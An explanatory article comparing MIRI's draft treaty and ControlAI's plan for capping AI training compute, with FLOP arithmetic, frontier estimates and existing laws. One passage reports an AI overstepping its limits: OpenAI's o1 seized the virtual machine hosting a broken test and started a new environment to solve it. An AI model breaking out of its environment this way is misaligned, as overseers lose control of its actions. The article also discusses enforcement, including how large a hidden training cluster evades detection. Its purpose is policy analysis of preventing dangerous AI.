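# Plans to Prevent Only Superintelligence That Cap AI Training Near or Below Today's Frontier

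## What is a training-compute cap, and how can it be aimed only at superintelligence?

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of arithmetic used to train a single AI model. Several groups have proposed such caps to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have drafted an international agreement built around one. The campaign group ControlAI wants to hold off superintelligence for at least twenty years. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for building AI tools that stay under human control instead. All three say they want to prevent superintelligence, not AI in general. Yet their proposed limits are near or below the size of training runs that companies have already completed, so the caps would apply to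 many models that nobody considers superintelligent.

### Counting the arithmetic

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts again and again as it processes data. This work is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second, a measure of how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where adding one to the exponent means ten times as much computing.

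Developers train a model in stages. The first, pre-training, is a large run in which the model learns general knowledge from a broad mass of data. Post-training is all the training that follows, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or rewarding the model for correct answers. A cap on training compute does not limit inference, which is the use of the finished model. One answer takes very little compute, but inference over a popular model's lifetime can take more than training did.

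Four quantities are enough to estimate the size of a run: the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (utilisation), and the time. NVIDIA's H100 chip is the usual yardstick, and analysts express the power of a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of that, because chips wait for memory and for each other; Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to methods from the research institute that keeps the main public database of training compute, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. A thousand H100s working for thirty days (2.6 million seconds) at 40 per cent therefore perform

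1,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, that run costs roughly $1.4 million.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is true only if the chips always run at top speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need five years.

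A second method estimates training compute from the model instead of the hardware. For the common type of language model, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector can compare the two estimates, using what is known about the chips to check a developer's account of the model, or the reverse.

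### Why regulators count compute and not capability

A law against superintelligence would ideally forbid a capability. But according to MIRI, people learn what a model can do only after training it, when a sufficiently dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. Compute can be estimated before training starts, because a developer has to plan how many chips to use and for how long. The developer is therefore unlikely to cross a compute limit by accident.

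Outsiders can check it too. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that the companies renting out the chips could confirm how much computing a customer used without revealing how the customer's model works. They add that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold falls on rich companies and spares small ones. (A low one loses some of this advantage, as the $1.4 million run above suggests.)

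A compute cap can limit capability only if the two are related. The evidence that they are comes from scaling laws, which are measured regularities showing that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as training compute, parameters and data grow together. Particular abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Whatever the cause, the FLOP count alone predicts a model's average error quite well, but is much less useful for predicting whether the model will be able to do some specific dangerous thing.

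Better algorithms and data also yield the same capability for less compute, so a fixed cap allows more capable models each year. The cap may allow a small specialised model that is dangerous and block a huge one that is harmless. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total.

Post-training has become the most awkward of these problems. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), methods developed around September 2024 for "reasoning" models let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. Developers then scaled up post-training very quickly. A cap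 that counted only pre-training would now miss a good part of what makes a model capable.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, with tests of those models then determining what precautions the developer must take. They would allow precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A cap relies on compute alone to decide whether a model may be trained, so a model above the cap is never available to test. MIRI defends this with its argument about timing. Filtering first and testing later works only if somebody can safely train the model and then examine it, and MIRI doubts that anybody can do this for superintelligence. The case for low caps depends on whether that doubt is also right for models far short of superintelligence, which is harder to establish.

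### Where the frontier lies

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest run as of December 2026 is almost certainly larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Seventeen months of growth at that pace from Grok 4 would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

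The hardware for such a run exists. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in half an hour and reach 4.6 × 10^27 in ninety days. That does not prove anyone has completed a run that large, and developers often keep secret how much compute they use. The frontier in late 2026 can therefore only be estimated at between 5 × 10^26 and several times 10^27 FLOP.

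Even published estimates of training compute are imprecise. Epoch AI has 90 per cent confidence that its best estimates are within a factor of three of the true figure, its middle grade within a factor of ten, and its most speculative within a factor of about thirty. For Grok 4, it started from an estimated 246 million H100-hours, a figure based on public statements by xAI that are often vague. Those hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, and reaching 5 × 10^26 takes nearly 60 per cent. The compute used for GPT-4.5 is even less certain. A list from mid-2025 put it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but by September Epoch AI expected the model's training to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4's, which would imply several times as much compute.

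"Frontier" can also mean two different things. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Most people mean the most capable models, which are no longer always the largest. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it at coding and search. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold every year.

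Some models close to the best used far less again. MIRI gives two examples, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | MIRI |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | MIRI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
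| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |

Grok 4 and gpt-oss-120B came out within about a month of each other, and their training compute differs by a factor of a hundred. (Both small models were near the frontier in 2025. By late 2026 they no longer are.)

"A cap below the frontier" could describe very different rules. In the summer of 2025, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have ruled out Grok 4 but allowed most of the strongest models. A limit of 10^25 would have ruled out nearly all of those models, but not DeepSeek-R1. Only a limit around 10^24, where the MIRI draft puts it, would also have stopped the small, efficient models. Anyone comparing a cap with the frontier therefore needs to give a number and a date, and specify which frontier they mean.

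### Thresholds already in law

Existing laws already use compute thresholds, but to trigger duties for developers rather than to cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Unlike the approach Heim and Koessler recommend, the EU counts compute used for post-training and for generating synthetic data.

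California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, again counting later fine-tuning. Developers above it must publish information about their new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework. A federal executive order of October 2023 had also set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked it on taking office.

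None of these laws bans training a model because of its size. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the European threshold, plus 22 more that it could not confidently place below it. The Act allowed developers to train all of them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one), and more than 200 by 2030.

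If legislators set a reporting threshold too low, developers file paperwork on some harmless models and the regulator has more to read, but a cap set too low by the same factor prevents those models from being built, so nobody finds out whether they were harmless. The European and Californian figures therefore lend little support to a cap at a similar level, because legislators never had to show that everything above them was too dangerous to build.

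### Aim, rule and margin

Every plan of this kind has an aim, the thing that must never be built, and a rule, what the law forbids. Here the aim is a level of capability and the rule is a limit on training FLOP. The plan's designers deliberately set the cap below the level they think dangerous, and that gap is the safety margin.

The margin is the ratio D/C, where C is the cap and D is the smallest amount of training compute with which somebody could produce superintelligence using the methods available at the time. The law sets C, but nobody knows D, as MIRI says outright, and D falls as methods improve. People can roughly measure a different ratio, that of the largest existing training run to the cap. For Grok 4 and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that ratio is about 500. If Grok 4 fell far short of superintelligence, the margin in 2025 was probably larger than 500, perhaps much larger, but no one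 can say by how much.

Two plans can also have the same rule but different aims. MIRI describes someone who worries about job losses and wants no model ever to surpass existing ones. That person might pick the same cap as someone who fears only superintelligence. But if they learned that D is far higher than anyone had supposed, only the person who fears superintelligence would have good reason to raise the cap.

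A training-compute cap also restricts ordinary large models, because a FLOP count doesn't show whether a model is superintelligent. The cap can be aimed only at superintelligence in the sense that its proposers choose the number, make exceptions, and would revise the rule based on what they think is needed to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's team says its goal is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. The team hopes that the unacceptable level of capability is above that of the best existing models, but it is unsure how far above, so it recommends keeping new models below the frontier.

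## How does the MIRI draft agreement get from banning superintelligence to a limit of 10^24 FLOP?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns MIRI's advice to keep new models below the frontier into a draft agreement of fifteen articles, and explains the choices behind each one. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would inspect data centres, test models and update the technical rules. The four researchers don't expect governments to adopt the agreement soon, and offer it as an end goal.

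### From a ban to a presumption

Under Article I, each country promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", and to stop anyone within its borders from doing so. Each country also makes a much wider promise not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they included this because they want to prevent people from building superintelligence by accident as well as on purpose, and they cannot tell when further progress would pass the point of no return.

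Article II defines superintelligence, for legal purposes, as any AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition states the agreement's purpose but doesn't give inspectors anything to measure. They could not safely test a model against it, because a model that met the definition would be able to kill everyone.

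The draft deals with this by presuming intent. If a developer exceeds the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation, the work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that trained a translation model above those limits without permission would legally count as trying to build superintelligence, even if it wanted only better translations. Article II has no provision for proving a harmless purpose afterwards, so the company would need to get permission first.

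The presumption matters because Article XII allows countries to take "Protective Actions" against anyone whose activities are aimed at superintelligence. Countries should normally begin with trade restrictions, sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council, but as a last resort they may sabotage or bomb the hardware. Any such action must be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council reviews it. Those conditions would probably protect the translation company's country from an air strike, but the FLOP count alone would still be enough to treat the company as aiming at superintelligence.

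Scher and colleagues also want to halt progress some way short of superintelligence. They expect AGI, meaning AI at about human level across all cognitive tasks, to come first. They worry that an AGI able to do AI research could start a feedback loop that leads to far more powerful systems within months or a few years, so they aim to stop before anyone builds one. The cap therefore has to stay below the smallest training run that could produce an automated AI researcher, which is presumably smaller than the smallest run that could produce superintelligence directly.

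MIRI also gives a practical reason for stopping early. As long as no existing model is dangerous to run, an agreement can restrict training and leave inference mostly alone. Once someone trains a model that could cause catastrophic harm, governments would have to control how people use it, which is more intrusive and harder to verify.

### What Article IV forbids

Article IV bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and requires developers to get approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold). It separately limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP.

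| Size of the run (FLOP) | Pre-training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as pre-training. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Article II counts each 8-bit operation in full, so developers can't get below the limit by switching to 8-bit numbers.

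To get approval for a mid-sized run, the developer must hand over all the training code, give the Coalition Technical Body supervised access to all the data, and estimate the total FLOP. One inspector from the United States and one from China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either can refuse, which would give each country a veto over every mid-sized model in the coalition. During training, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.

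Runs above 10^22 FLOP are also limited to methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. MIRI explains in its post on the thresholds that monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and that any newer algorithm would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research. The list therefore limits how much capability a developer can get from a permitted run, and it helps inspectors detect illegal research they might otherwise miss.

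The limit on post-training is mainly about existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The weights (trained parameters) of many of these models are public, so anyone can download and run them. The researchers concluded that nobody could stop people from using these models, but that governments could stop them from substantially retraining the models. Article II counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, however large the run.

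This limit is tight for the biggest models, at about a fortieth of the compute that MIRI estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and about a five-thousandth of what Grok 4 took. xAI could keep selling Grok 4 indefinitely, but could change it only slightly in any one run. Articles II and IV do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together toward the limit. Each run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, so inspectors could refuse a series of them, but a series of smaller runs would need no approval.

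"Existing" means existing on the day the agreement takes effect, so more models become exempt the longer governments delay. In August 2025, the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being used. An agreement that took effect at the end of 2026 would also exempt every model trained between those dates, including many far stronger than any the drafters had seen. If the drafters' judgement doesn't hold for those newer models, the agreement would need controls on inference that the draft doesn't contain.

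The last part of Article IV lets the Technical Body authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, though either member of the Executive Council can veto them. With an exception, a developer could train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Below that level, the Technical Body could presume approval for a whole class of runs. The draft has no test for what counts as safe and no upper limit on the size of an exempt run, so how much harmless AI the agreement would forbid depends heavily on future officials. A generous Director-General could exempt most specialised models. A general-purpose chatbot would be much harder to exempt, because its usefulness comes from the same broad ability that the agreement is meant to restrict.

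### Closing the ways round the cap

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, someone could eventually train a dangerous model on home computers.

Article VIII therefore restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or drastically cheaper to train, and into ways of spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites. It also restricts research into the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and better techniques for manufacturing them. The Technical Body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling,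 would stay legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive ability.

The researchers call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they aren't excited about this one. They hope it will do negligible harm outside AI but concede that it may have to be "somewhat broad" within the field. They could hardly drop it and keep the cap, though, because they chose 10^24 FLOP based on what the algorithms of 2025 can do, and that basis no longer holds if algorithms keep improving.

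Somebody might also train an illegal model on unmonitored hardware. Article V would give countries 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

The size of this unmonitored cluster determines how long it would take to cheat. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, with which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, and 50 per cent utilisation. The whole cluster then performs

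16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At that speed it reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^23 takes 73 days, and reaching 10^24 takes two years. (This explains MIRI's figure of 730 days: the chips need to run at top speed to match it only if they use 16-bit numbers.)

Anyone with an unmonitored cluster of the maximum legal size could exceed the Monitored Threshold in just over a week without an inspector noticing. Exceeding the Strict Threshold would be much harder, because it would take a single secret run lasting two years on ageing hardware. The drafters consider this acceptable because models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

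Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem because, under the same assumptions, a hundred H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months and a thousand would take twelve days. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. If they are right, the 10^24 limit would be hardest to enforce against somebody with between about a hundred and a few thousand chips, who could finish an illegal run within months or days. The draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find such people.

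### Why 10^24 and not another number

The articles described so far would also work with a Strict Threshold of 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24. MIRI's post gives the reasons for choosing 10^24, which are judgements rather than a calculation.

The first reason is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. MIRI argues that scaling laws are little help because they predict a model's average error, which somebody would still have to connect to abilities in the real world. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, which was not true in 2025. MIRI acknowledges that the Strict Threshold would be "a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. The Monitored Threshold would be another gamble, that 10^22 FLOP is too little even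 with improved methods, since people training smaller models in secret could use illegally developed algorithms.

The next reason is that current models may already be near some dangerous capabilities. When MIRI wrote the post, AI companies had recently begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. There were also anecdotes of AI noticeably speeding up the companies' own research, and OpenAI had announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIRI thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years. It also distrusts tests that might show models are further from these capabilities, because testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do.

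From these two points MIRI concludes that the cap should be cautious. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the draft, compared AI development to driving through fog toward a cliff. The driver knows that the edge gets closer every second but cannot see it, and so should brake. The comparison explains why someone might want to stop early, but it doesn't give a stopping distance, and a cap has to have one. (Whether not knowing where superintelligence begins can justify a cap this low is a separate argument.)

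The cap is low partly because MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after the post. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieved in 2025. That range happens to include the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both of which MIRI considered safe in the relevant sense. So the cap can be read as an attempt to keep new models at about the level of the small, efficient models of 2025.

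But MIRI also considered the largest models of 2025 safe in that sense, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the Strict Threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the two-year delay would account for a factor of nine. The remaining factor of more than fifty has to come from the other considerations: the chance that dangerous capabilities were close, the chance that some research continues despite the ban, and a general preference for erring on the low side. MIRI suspects that efficiency is improving much faster than threefold a year, in which case the delay would explain more of the gap. The post gives no weights for these considerations, so a reader could accept all of them and still arrive at 10^25.

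A higher cap would have been easier to monitor, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a run of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI acknowledges this but says that it chose not to give the point much weight. It describes its thresholds as only "somewhat monitorable" and doubts that governments could reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen H100s. MIRI thus accepted a rule that is harder to enforce in return for a larger safety margin. This works against its own aim, because each tenfold cut in the cap also cuts tenfold the hardware that a cheat has to hide.

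The effect on ordinary users shaped the Monitored Threshold more than the Strict one. MIRI wanted the Monitored Threshold to be high enough that hobbyists would not break the rules by mistake and computing unrelated to AI would be unaffected. Reaching it would take a week of continuous computing on half a million dollars' worth of chips, which is hard to do by accident.

### Stopping superintelligence or freezing the frontier

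MIRI recommends staying below the frontier only because it doesn't know how far above it the danger begins. It distinguishes its aim from a permanent freeze at the present level, even though the low cap makes the draft look like a plan to stop all progress in AI.

At first, a developer could not tell these two aims apart, because both would forbid the same training runs. The aims would diverge later if evidence emerged that larger runs were safe. MIRI suggests that if the halt held and progress in algorithms and data stopped, researchers might be able to reliably predict what larger runs would produce. Scaling laws assume fixed methods, and that assumption would then hold. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body can require tests of new models within the limits and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need revising.

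The MIRI draft agreement allows the cap to be raised, but it says much less about raising it than about lowering it. Its notes on Article XIII mostly concern what to do if capabilities gradually increase despite the research ban. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to raise the cap, and tests of models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP can provide only limited evidence about a model trained with a hundred times more.

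### "Slightly below" and "far lower"

Scher and colleagues describe the Strict Threshold as "slightly below" the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI says in its post that the thresholds are "far lower than today's frontier models". These descriptions seem to conflict, though both come from the same team.

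"Frontier" can refer to capability or to training compute. The cap is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models in capability, but the largest models used hundreds of times more compute than the cap allows. MIRI's post puts the threshold far below the frontier models and "a little lower" than DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

The small gap is a better guide to how capable a new model under the cap could be. If training efficiency triples each year, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after about one year. The large gap better shows how much the cap would disrupt the industry, because the leading companies would have to shrink their biggest runs by a factor of several hundred or more. "Slightly below" on its own makes that disruption sound small. The notes on Article IV also understate it by saying that "some AI models trained today"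 would exceed the limit, although they count at least fifty that already had.

### Earlier and later versions

The limit of 10^24 FLOP predates the November 2025 report. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That draft has the same limits of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, the same definition of superintelligence and the same presumption about unauthorised training. Much of its commentary is also identical, including the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.

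The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, open to all countries, with a fifteen-seat Executive Council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five seats and elected countries the other ten, and most decisions would need only a majority. The November draft replaces this with a council of two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

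The November draft also makes the rules for mid-sized runs much stricter. Under the book's treaty, a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP had to report it to the agency and could go ahead if the agency did not reply within thirty days. The agency could extend that period, and a country could appeal if the delay became excessive. The commentary describes this as "reporting but not approval". The November draft instead requires both inspectors to sign, and it adds a list of approved techniques. It also changes how exceptions are granted for uses such as medicine. The book's treaty required the votes of two thirds of a fifteen-seat council, whereas the November draft lets the Technical Body grant exceptions unless the United States or China objects.

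Both versions require the developer to disclose the training code and give supervised access to the data. The earlier version lets a developer start a run after a month without a reply, while the November version requires two signatures and allows only methods on an approved list. These added restrictions make a harmful surprise less likely, which might have been a reason to allow larger runs. The November version keeps the same cap, so it is stricter overall. It doesn't explain whether a higher cap was considered.

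The limit on cluster size has changed between versions. In his August 2025 talk, Scher put it at eight H100-equivalents, which cost $200,000 to $300,000. Eight chips would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. The online treaty doubles the limit to sixteen, with a note saying that the book describes eight as clearly safe and that sixteen is "likely" safe for some time yet. The November draft kept sixteen but added a limit on the chips' combined memory, to make it harder to spread an illegal run across many small clusters. The drafters say that governments might have to return to eight.

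Later versions keep these figures. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats the three training limits and the sixteen-chip line, and adds that a well-funded university laboratory has about sixteen H100s. The earlier documents stressed how little the line would affect hobbyists. The new comparison suggests that it would affect universities sooner, since a laboratory with slightly more hardware would have to place it under international monitoring.

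In July 2026 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the main text in the proceedings of a conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They left out the agreement's articles, referring readers to the full report, but kept the thresholds and the reasons for them. They also still listed DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B as near-frontier models "of today", eighteen months after R1's release. MIRI has said that it isn't tied to these numbers and expects negotiators to revise them. But it allowed one to two years for delay, and the first has now passed. By the drafters' estimate of threefold progress a year, a developer with 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2026 could train a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3, which the cap was originally meant to stay slightly below.

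## What would ControlAI's plan restrict, and for how long?

ControlAI relies less on a compute cap than MIRI does. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The plan would require licences for large training runs and ban certain kinds of AI regardless of size. In 2023 Miotti had proposed a flat ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, the figure that MIRI later chose. ControlAI's briefs for lawmakers no longer contain that ban. They set a threshold above which a developer needs permission, but no upper limit on the size of a run.

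### Three phases and twenty years

The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, countries would pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least twenty years. In Phase 1, they would create international institutions so that the restrictions survive competition between countries. In Phase 2, scientists would work out how to measure and predict intelligence, and use that knowledge to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

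Miotti explained the choice of twenty years in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called the number a "forcing function" because it makes the designers ask whether their measures would hold for that long, not just whether each one helps a little. He also thinks governments and scientists need about that much time, given how often large projects run late. The plan assumes superintelligence could arrive within three to fifteen years if nobody intervenes, so the measures would have to last more than fifteen years.

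The restrictions would last at least twenty years and would not expire automatically. Miotti would go further only once people know how to control superintelligence, and even in Phase 2 he wants "transformative AI, not super intelligence". In Phase 1, a joint international laboratory called GUARD could do advanced research that private companies may not, and would share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. A separate agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor computing power and check that countries enforce the rules.

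Miotti says the plan would leave other AI development alone, and he expects AI to automate most labour even without superintelligence. But one of his proposals makes that harder, because regulators would test AI systems against remote workers on the same tasks and treat any system that did better as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute it had used. A general-purpose system able to replace most office workers would therefore come under the licensing rules. Like MIRI, Miotti wants restrictions to begin at about human level, because an AI that capable could also do AI research.

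### Rules that apply at any size

Miotti considers compute the best available proxy for capability, but he thinks regulators can't always rely on it. Better algorithms can also make models more capable, and OpenAI's o1 model gained ability by computing for longer when it answered a question. The plan therefore adds prohibitions that do not depend on training compute. ControlAI now presents them to lawmakers through a campaign called the Direct Institutional Plan. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its short brief for that campaign, lists four such prohibitions.

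The first forbids superintelligence itself, which the brief describes as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks". The other three deal with ways a developer or an AI system might escape the limits.

One of these limits forbids using AI systems to improve other AI systems. Without it, Miotti argues, a permitted model could help design a stronger successor faster than people could follow, and the other limits would soon have little effect. The rule applies to "found systems", whose abilities come from mathematical optimisation rather than from human-written code. Miotti's clearest example of what he wants to stop is GPT-4 helping considerably with the development of GPT-5. Using AI to design chips or to transcribe a meeting of AI developers would stay legal, and courts would decide the cases in between.

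Readers of *A Narrow Path* on LessWrong disputed how much the rule would cover. One expected it to be too unpopular to pass, or too weak to be useful if softened. ControlAI replied that the rule applied to only a small part of all AI activity, and was told in response that nearly every useful system, including ChatGPT, is a found system. The definition is broad but the forbidden act is fairly narrow, so both sides have a point. The rule would mainly restrict the AI companies' own engineers. According to Miotti, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models in 2024 to speed up work on the next ones, so they would immediately have had to change how they worked, whatever the size of their training runs.

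Another rule forbids AI systems from breaking out of the environment a developer runs them in. Miotti gives an example from OpenAI's tests of o1, where a fault in a computer-security challenge meant the model could not solve it as intended. The model gained control of the virtual machine hosting the challenge, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It got through one of the barriers containing it but did not leave the server.

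The brief extends this rule well beyond escapes. A regulator could also stop an AI from using outside systems or networks "even with authorisation", if the regulator considered the degree or scope of access unsafe. It could therefore ban ordinary AI agents, such as an assistant with permission to read its owner's email and book flights online, though it might choose not to.

The ban on "unbounded" AI could turn out to be the widest of the four. It requires a safety case, meaning a robust argument that a system won't use dangerous capabilities. This is easy for specialised systems. A model that only looks for cancer in scans can't hack a computer, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, does nothing else. Miotti believes that general-purpose models could pass too, for instance if a developer could show that a model had learned nothing about chemistry. But he also says that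 developers don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, and may still be discovering new abilities a year later. If he is right, hardly any general-purpose model of 2024 could have passed, including models far too small to need a training licence. (In ControlAI's American version of the brief, a stray negative reverses the rule, so that it permits only systems for which nobody can make a safety case.)

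### What needs a licence

The brief proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP and have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks, including how to shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. A cloud provider or data centre would need a compute licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s and have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. Anyone developing an application with a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application added no significant capability. The American version and ControlAI's British version use the same figures.

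About a hundred H100s reach 10^17 FLOP/s at top speed, in the number format common in training. At 2025 prices they cost around $3 million. If they ran at 40 per cent utilisation, a training run large enough to need a licence would take them

10^25 / (0.4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or about eight years. A developer could not cross the training line in any useful time at a single data centre too small to need a compute licence.

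In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Miotti said the plan would limit the total computing power of each data centre as well as individual training runs, at a level he called "pretty high". Inspectors could then calculate how long a cheat would need to finish an illegal run with the chips already on site, like the "breakout time" calculated for nuclear weapons. A cheat might try to spread the run over many sites, but Miotti thinks slow connections between them would make this inefficient, and that monitoring and sanctions could deal with the remaining risk.

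The training threshold is the same as the one in the European Union's AI Act, but under ControlAI's proposal a developer would need a licence to exceed it. Of the models released in 2024, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 would have needed a licence, but DeepSeek-V3 would not. The largest training runs of late 2026 probably use between fifty and several hundred times as much computing power as the threshold. Smaller, efficient models can still stay below it, and the proposal includes the comparison with remote workers partly to cover them.

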